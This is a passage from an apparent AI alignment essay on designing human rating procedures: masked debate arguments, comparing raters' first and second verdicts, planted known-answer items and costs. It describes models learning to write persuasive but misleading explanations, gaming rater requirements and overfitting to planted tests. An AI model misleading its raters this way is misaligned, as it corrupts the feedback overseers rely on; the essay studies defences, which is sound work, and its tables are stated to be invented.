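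2. The organiser merges the facts from both opening speeches into one shuffled list, so neither side's selection comes first. The judge records a first verdict.
3. An editor rewrites both sides' arguments in plain words and at similar length. The judge reads these masked versions and records a second verdict.
4. The debaters reply to each other, and the judge gives a final verdict. A judge who switches sides reads another round first, and if the abandoned verdict was a confident one, a second judge repeats the whole process.

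The debaters do not see any of the verdicts. The editor replaces jargon but leaves errors of reasoning for the opponent to attack. An AI could do this editing, provided it doesn't know which answer is right. AISI similarly suggests using AI paraphrasers to keep sensitive information from people who audit an AI's actions. Paraphrasing can change an argument's meaning, so each debater should be able to object to the edited version. A technical term may also be the most precise way to make a sound point, and replacing it would then hurt the honest side.

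Researchers could test masking by showing judges Liu and colleagues' debates with and without it and checking whether the manipulated side's 8.6-point advantage shrinks. This would need a much larger experiment than the original. Given the uncertainty in the original result, detecting a halving of the advantage would take roughly 2,600 judges per version, or about $23,000 in basic fees for both versions at $4.50 per judge.

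That is a small sum compared with what may depend on the answer. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how debate could help align a superintelligent AI, and one of the conditions for this to work is "good human input".

### Which verdict should train the model

By the second verdict, the rater has more information but has also read text that may have evolved to persuade. Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the explanations correct, and s the share of right ones that they spoil. Then

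accuracy of second verdicts = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe the same raters before and after a model has learned to write more persuasive explanations.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong first verdicts corrected | 50% | 25% |
| Right first verdicts spoiled | 15% | 30% |
| Second verdicts that are right | 71% | 52% |
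| Verdicts that changed | 29% | 28% |
| Changed verdicts that ended up right | 69% | 36% |

Raters' second verdicts are 11 points more accurate than their first before training, but eight points less accurate after training. Raters change their minds almost equally often before and after training, so a developer who monitored only the number of reversals would not notice the difference.

Keeping only the comparisons on which both verdicts agree would not help much either. Those verdicts are right 72% of the time before training (0.51/0.71) and 58% of the time after it (0.42/0.72).

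Second verdicts are more accurate than first verdicts only when c/s is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the raters' initial accuracy, c is the rate at which they correct wrong verdicts, and s is the rate at which they spoil right ones. For raters who start at 60%, c must be more than 1.5 times s. For raters who start at 80%, it must be more than four times s. With the same c and s, the explanations that raised accuracy from 60% to 71% would lower an 80% rater's accuracy to 78%, because that rater has fewer wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones to spoil.

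Training on first verdicts also gives the model no incentive to make its explanations more persuasive, because raters give those verdicts before they read the explanations. In *Blind to the Truth?*, context biased people's overall verdicts on a witness but not their scores on specific criteria, which gives some support to relying on the earlier, narrower judgment. But a model with no reward for its explanations may explain badly. A developer could train explanations separately, on questions with known answers, and reward only clear explanations of right answers.

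A sensible rule would be to train on first verdicts by default, and to use second verdicts for a type of question only while tests show that they are more accurate. Second verdicts would probably be more accurate on the Linda puzzle, since most people start out wrong and the correct explanation is easy to follow. Neither verdict is worth training on when both are close to guesswork.

### Measuring the change with known answers

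To estimate c and s, a developer needs to mix comparisons with known answers into raters' ordinary work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses similar measures for AI advice, in cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is wrong, which corresponds to spoiled verdicts. Under-reliance is how often the person doesn't switch when the AI's answer is right, which corresponds to uncorrected mistakes.

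Planted items must be hard enough to be informative. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people each rated 113 items, of which 13 were planted tests, and both got all 13 right. This shows that they were paying attention, but a rater who gets 80% of such items right would still get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. Items for measuring persuasion should come with the current model's best arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

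After each round of training, the developer could have the new model write explanations for a set of questions with known answers. Some raters would see these, and others would see the explanations from the first round. If c falls and s rises only with the new explanations, the model has become more misleading. If the same happens with the old ones, the raters have changed, perhaps because they are tired or have come to trust the model more.

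With 200 planted comparisons per round, a change as large as the one in the table would be easy to detect. Spoiled verdicts would rise from about 18 to 36 out of 120, and corrected verdicts would fall from 40 to 20 out of 80. With only 40 comparisons per round, the rise in spoiled verdicts could easily be due to chance.

The same items can show whether raters have become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones or have only changed their threshold, meaning how much evidence they require. *Can we trust the judge?* proposed applying this kind of analysis, signal detection theory, to the judges of AI debates. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy measures can miss a change in threshold. It reports that the threshold stays close to its level without AI when AI support is built around hypotheses, but not when the support recommends an answer. This is a reason to show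 both explanations together in step 4, with no recommendation.

### What it would cost

Liu and colleagues paid their judges the equivalent of $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute. Suppose an ordinary comparison takes three minutes and costs 90 cents, the extra writing and the additional verdict add two minutes, and 15% of comparisons go to a second rater. These are guesses, since nobody has timed the procedure.

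| Addition | Extra cost per comparison |
|---|---|
| Two more minutes for the first rater | $0.60 |
| A second rater for 15% of comparisons | about $0.22 |
| Planted items, at 5% of the total | about $0.09 |
| Total | about $0.91 |

The cost per comparison would roughly double, excluding the software and the work of preparing planted items. Harder questions already cost more to rate. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about seven minutes on each question, which cost roughly £2 in pay.

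On a fixed budget, the developer would get half as many ratings. AISI lists this trade-off between the number of ratings and the time spent on each among its open questions. Cutting 10,000 ratings of two equally good answers to 5,000 would raise the typical random error from about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Removing even one percentage point of systematic bias would justify that increase, but a procedure that removed no bias would only make the data noisier. A developer could first try the procedure on a few per cent of comparisons to measure how far ordinary ratings depart from the more careful ones.

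### Objections

Hiding details from raters can remove context they need. A good answer about a painkiller depends on whether the person asking is pregnant, and a rater who doesn't know this may reward dangerous advice. A developer can adapt Thompson's test for forensic evidence by showing the rater any detail that would change what counts as a good answer, which includes the pregnancy but not the model's name. But in a long personal conversation, almost any detail might matter. Oberlader and Verschuere make a similar point about forensic psychology. In such cases, the best a developer can do is let raters request more information and record when they received it.

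A harder objection is that raters can't judge expert work unaided, so their first verdicts are worthless. *Human-AI complementarity* describes how people find AI output harder to verify as tasks become more complex, and proposes using AI to help them. For such work, the objection is largely right. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, first verdicts were right only 55% of the time. Verdicts that inaccurate are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring how the explanations changed the rater's judgment. The developer then has to pay for experts or break the question into parts that a layperson can check. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-generated safety research may contain arguments that no human can evaluate, and changing the reading order won't help with those.

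A first verdict can also bias how a rater weighs later evidence. In simple perceptual tasks, *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* found that people who were highly confident in a decision gave extra weight to later evidence that supported it. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports that people similarly tend to favour evidence consistent with an earlier decision. Reviewing confident reversals could make this worse, because raters may learn to keep their first answer to avoid a review. Yan's trainees showed no clear sign of becoming too rigid, but the experiment couldn't rule it out. If planted items show that good explanations rarely correct wrong verdicts, the developer could have different raters judge the answers with and without explanations, so that no rater has a first verdict to defend. The developer could still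 compare the two groups' accuracy, but couldn't count how many verdicts the explanations corrected or made wrong.

Many long outputs have no bare answer to separate from the explanation. A program can be divided to some extent, because the rater can write tests from the specification and see the results before reading the code or its comments. A research report can be shown first as a list of conclusions, but someone has to write that list, and if the model does, it gets another chance to persuade the rater. A mathematical proof is an argument from start to finish, and dividing a poem this way would leave nothing useful to rate. For proofs and poems, only the first two steps apply, and the second makes little sense for a poem.

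Finally, models will adapt to the procedure. If first verdicts provide the reward, training will favour bare answers that look right, perhaps with a precise figure such as "94.7%" because it suggests a calculation. If most raters write similar requirements in step 2, the model will learn to satisfy them conspicuously, whether or not the answer is correct. A fingerprint laboratory can validate a procedure and use it for years, but a developer would have to retest this one after every round of training. The planted items can also lose their value if a developer repeatedly uses the same 200 questions to choose the version of a model that misleads raters least. This would select for good behaviour on those questions, so the developer would need a second set that played no part in the choice.
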